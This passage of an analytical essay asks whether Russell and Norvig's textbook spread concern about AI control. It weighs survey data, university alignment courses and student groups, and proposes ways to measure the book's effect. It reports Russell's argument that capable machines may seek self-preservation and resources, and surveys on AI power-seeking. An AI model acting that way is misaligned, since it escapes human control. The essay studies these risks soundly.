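These courses reach few people compared with general AI courses, and their students were often already interested in the subject. Harvard's course had 65 students (Harvard University, *2025 Fall Harvard FAS Course Evaluation*, 2025), who had to apply for a place (*AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, 2025). Such an elective shows that a university considers the subject respectable, which supports the poster's claim about legitimacy, but it is almost no evidence for the claim that every graduate knows about the problem.

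### What researchers think of Russell's argument

The research group AI Impacts put Russell's argument to people who publish on AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It showed them a summary Russell wrote in 2014, which claims that the objective given to a machine may not match human values, and that any sufficiently capable machine will try to stay in existence and acquire resources to achieve its objective. Russell explains that a machine optimizing some variables will often push the others to extreme values, and concludes that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

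The answers show how researchers regard the danger that assistance games are supposed to reduce, but they show nothing about assistance games themselves, because the summary doesn't mention machines that are uncertain about their objectives.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and received 738 responses between June 12 and August 3, 2022, a response rate of 17 percent. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recruited from six conferences and journals, offered participants $50, and received 2,778 responses in October 2023, a response rate of 15 percent. Only some respondents in each survey saw the questions about Russell's argument, which had the same wording both times.

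| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the most important problems in the field | 21% | 13% |
| A very important problem | 37% | 41% |
| A moderately important problem | 24% | 32% |
| Not an important problem | 14% | 9% |
| Not a real problem | 4% | 5% |
| More valuable to work on today than other AI problems | 27% | 31% |
| Less valuable to work on today | 40% | 30% |
| Harder than other AI problems | 57% | 57% |

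In both years, more than half of respondents called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and fewer than one in five dismissed it. This is good evidence that the argument was respectable among researchers by the summer of 2022.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that since 2016 researchers have come to rate the problem as more important, more urgent and harder. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. However, the surveys defined safety research broadly, including work to make models easier to interpret.

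Between 2022 and 2023 the answers moved toward the middle. If about as many people answered the question on importance in 2022 as the 263 who answered the one on safety research, the fall in the top two answers combined, from 58 to 54 percent, is within the margin of error of about 6.5 points. The fall in the top answer alone, from 21 to 13 percent, is probably real. The wider choice of conferences in 2023 doesn't seem to explain this fall, since Grace and colleagues found that that year's respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had very similar opinions to the rest.

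#### Agreement without much alarm

Other answers from 2023 fit less well with the idea that the worried side won. In the preprint of the same study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that 55 percent of respondents thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers therefore consider Russell's argument important but think most people who worry about AI are confused.

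They also seem to doubt the part of the argument that the safety framing depends on most. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait the median respondent rated as less likely than not. Still, the median respondent gave a 10 percent probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent.

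A separate 2023 poll, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite, covered 216 computer science professors, a group closer to the people who choose textbooks. Of these, 72 percent were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17 percent were pessimistic. Instructors who expect AI to go well have less reason to spend a lecture on its risks, though they can still teach them.

Researchers' reasons for working on alignment have also broadened. According to the review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), the threat of uncontrollable machines strongly influenced early work, but superintelligence is no longer most of the problem. A growing literature on "value alignment" therefore does not by itself indicate that Russell's concern about control has spread.

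#### What these surveys can't show

AI Impacts printed the argument above the questions, so a respondent who had never heard of it could still call it very important. Some may also have rated it highly out of politeness to a famous colleague. The answers measure whether researchers accept the argument when they see it. To test whether they already knew it, AI Impacts would have had to ask them what could go wrong with a very capable machine before giving them any argument.

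Most respondents had also entered the field too early to have learned AI from the fourth edition. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so half had started by about autumn 2018. If one respondent in ten had studied from the new edition, and it made them 20 percentage points more likely to call the problem very important, the overall share would rise by only 2 points, too little for even the larger survey to detect reliably.

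AI Impacts' breakdown by seniority offers a rough check, though for a different question. Overall, 57.8 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The figure was 54.4 percent among those who had been in their field for at least five years, so newcomers must have been more worried, as the textbook explanation predicts. But it was 58.8 percent among those who had started a PhD by 2018, well before the fourth edition, so the remaining respondents, who started later or had no PhD, must have been slightly less worried than average. The two comparisons point in opposite directions, and neither difference is large.

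### Chatbots, companies, student groups and public warnings

The textbook is one of several possible explanations for these changes, and most of the others became important within three years of its publication. Timing is the best way to tell the explanations apart.

In the University of Toronto's *About This Course* (2024), the instructor of an alignment course that began in January 2024 wrote that, as far as they knew, it was only the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course. All but one of the others had started in the previous six months. If the textbook had prompted these courses, they should have started appearing in 2021 or 2022. Their arrival in the second half of 2023 fits much better with chatbots as the cause, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the instructor gives the rapid progress of AI as the reason for the course. The instructor also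 describes a field that had mostly developed outside the academic mainstream, with its basic ideas scattered across the internet, which is hard to reconcile with the concern with safety having won acceptance in 2020.

This count is one person's impression, and it depends on how one defines a course on alignment. The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* was already running in autumn 2022, so the university must have planned it before ChatGPT was released.

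However, chatbots can't explain the change among researchers. AI Impacts finished its 2022 survey almost four months before ChatGPT came out, and most respondents already thought the problem very important. The textbook came out between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, when the change happened, but so did *Human Compatible* and a great deal of research. A survey from 2020 would have helped. Another group surveyed researchers in 2019, but it reworded many of the questions, so AI Impacts warns that much of the data is not directly comparable.

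Public warnings explain researchers' views even less well. Two widely signed open letters about AI risk appeared in 2023, and governments began to discuss regulation. Both happened between the two surveys, yet the share of researchers who considered Russell's problem at least very important did not rise. The warnings may still have affected students or the deans who approve new courses.

Companies have clearly shaped what the dedicated courses teach. Of the ten guest lecturers on Harvard's schedule, eight work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the other two work at Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which specialize in AI safety. All five papers required before the session on training language models came from companies. This is partly because the instructor, Boaz Barak, also works part-time at OpenAI, and he writes in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) that it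 is easier for him to get speakers from there. Google DeepMind also offers students its own 75 minutes of talks and exercises, *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*.

Student groups are the best-documented route, because they say where they got their material. TAISI copied its curriculum from BlueDot, and BASIS adapted its policy course from one at Harvard. Neither they nor BlueDot credits the textbook. BlueDot's course goes back to the program in Cambridge, which was running a year before ChatGPT, so student interest was not just a reaction to chatbots. The program has grown from 150 people in that early round to more than 10,000 alumni, according to BlueDot's *AGI Strategy*.

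In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, three students in the Harvard class explain why they took it. One became interested because of AI's progress on competition problems in mathematics and programming, and the others mention a student group and a popular book that was not Russell's. Three students are far too few to generalize from, but more courses could easily ask students how they came to the subject.

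#### Russell's influence and the textbook's

A course or survey that clearly draws on Russell may not have drawn on the textbook. The Toronto course page opens with the question "what if we succeed?", which is very close to the title of the last section of the textbook's first edition. But Russell has used the phrase in talks and articles for years, and the instructor could have thought of it independently. AI Impacts is a clearer case, because it asked researchers about Russell's argument in 2016, four years before the fourth edition, and took the wording from something he had written in 2014.

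Policy would raise the same difficulty. If a law or an official definition of AI used language like Russell's, that would be evidence of his influence, but the influence could have come through advice he gave governments in person. The wording would be evidence of the textbook's influence only if the people who wrote it cited the book or said they had learned the idea from it.

### How to isolate the textbook's effect

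The most practical test is to compare students taught before and after a course changes edition. The test also needs a similar course that keeps the old edition, because students in 2027 will have heard more about AI from other sources than students in 2026. Researchers could ask students in both courses, at the end of term, what could go wrong with a very capable machine, and count those who explain that a wrong objective could put it beyond human control.

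| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course that moves to the fourth edition | 30% | 45% | +15 points |
| Course that keeps the third edition | 28% | 38% | +10 points |

In this invented example, 10 of the 15 points would probably have come anyway, so the new edition probably accounts for the other 5. This assumes that both courses would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The 5 points also reflect the difference between the two editions rather than the full effect of reading about the risk, since Russell and Norvig already discussed the end of the human race in 2009.

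To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 5 points, the researchers would need about 2,800 students in each of the four groups (2.8² × 0.895 / 0.05², where 0.895 is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four percentages). For an effect of 15 points, about 310 per group would be enough. Students in the same class influence one another, so the real numbers would be higher, and the study would need many departments. The study is still possible while some departments teach from the third edition, but it gets harder as they switch.

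The instructor of a large course could run a cleaner experiment. They would assign sections 1.1.5 and 1.5, about four pages, to a random half of the students in the second week and to the other half in the last week, and test everyone in between. With 900 students, this would reliably detect a difference of about nine points. The experiment would measure how the pages affect students who are told to read them, but not how many instructors assign them.

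Researchers could also look for signs of the book in students' answers. A paperclip maximizer is weak evidence that a student has read it, since students can meet that example almost anywhere. A robot called Robbie trying to book a hotel room for Harriet is much better evidence, because that example comes from section 16.7. A student who repeats the mistaken "if and only if" claim about off switches from chapter 1 has probably also read Russell and Norvig, or at least the passage that the poster put online.
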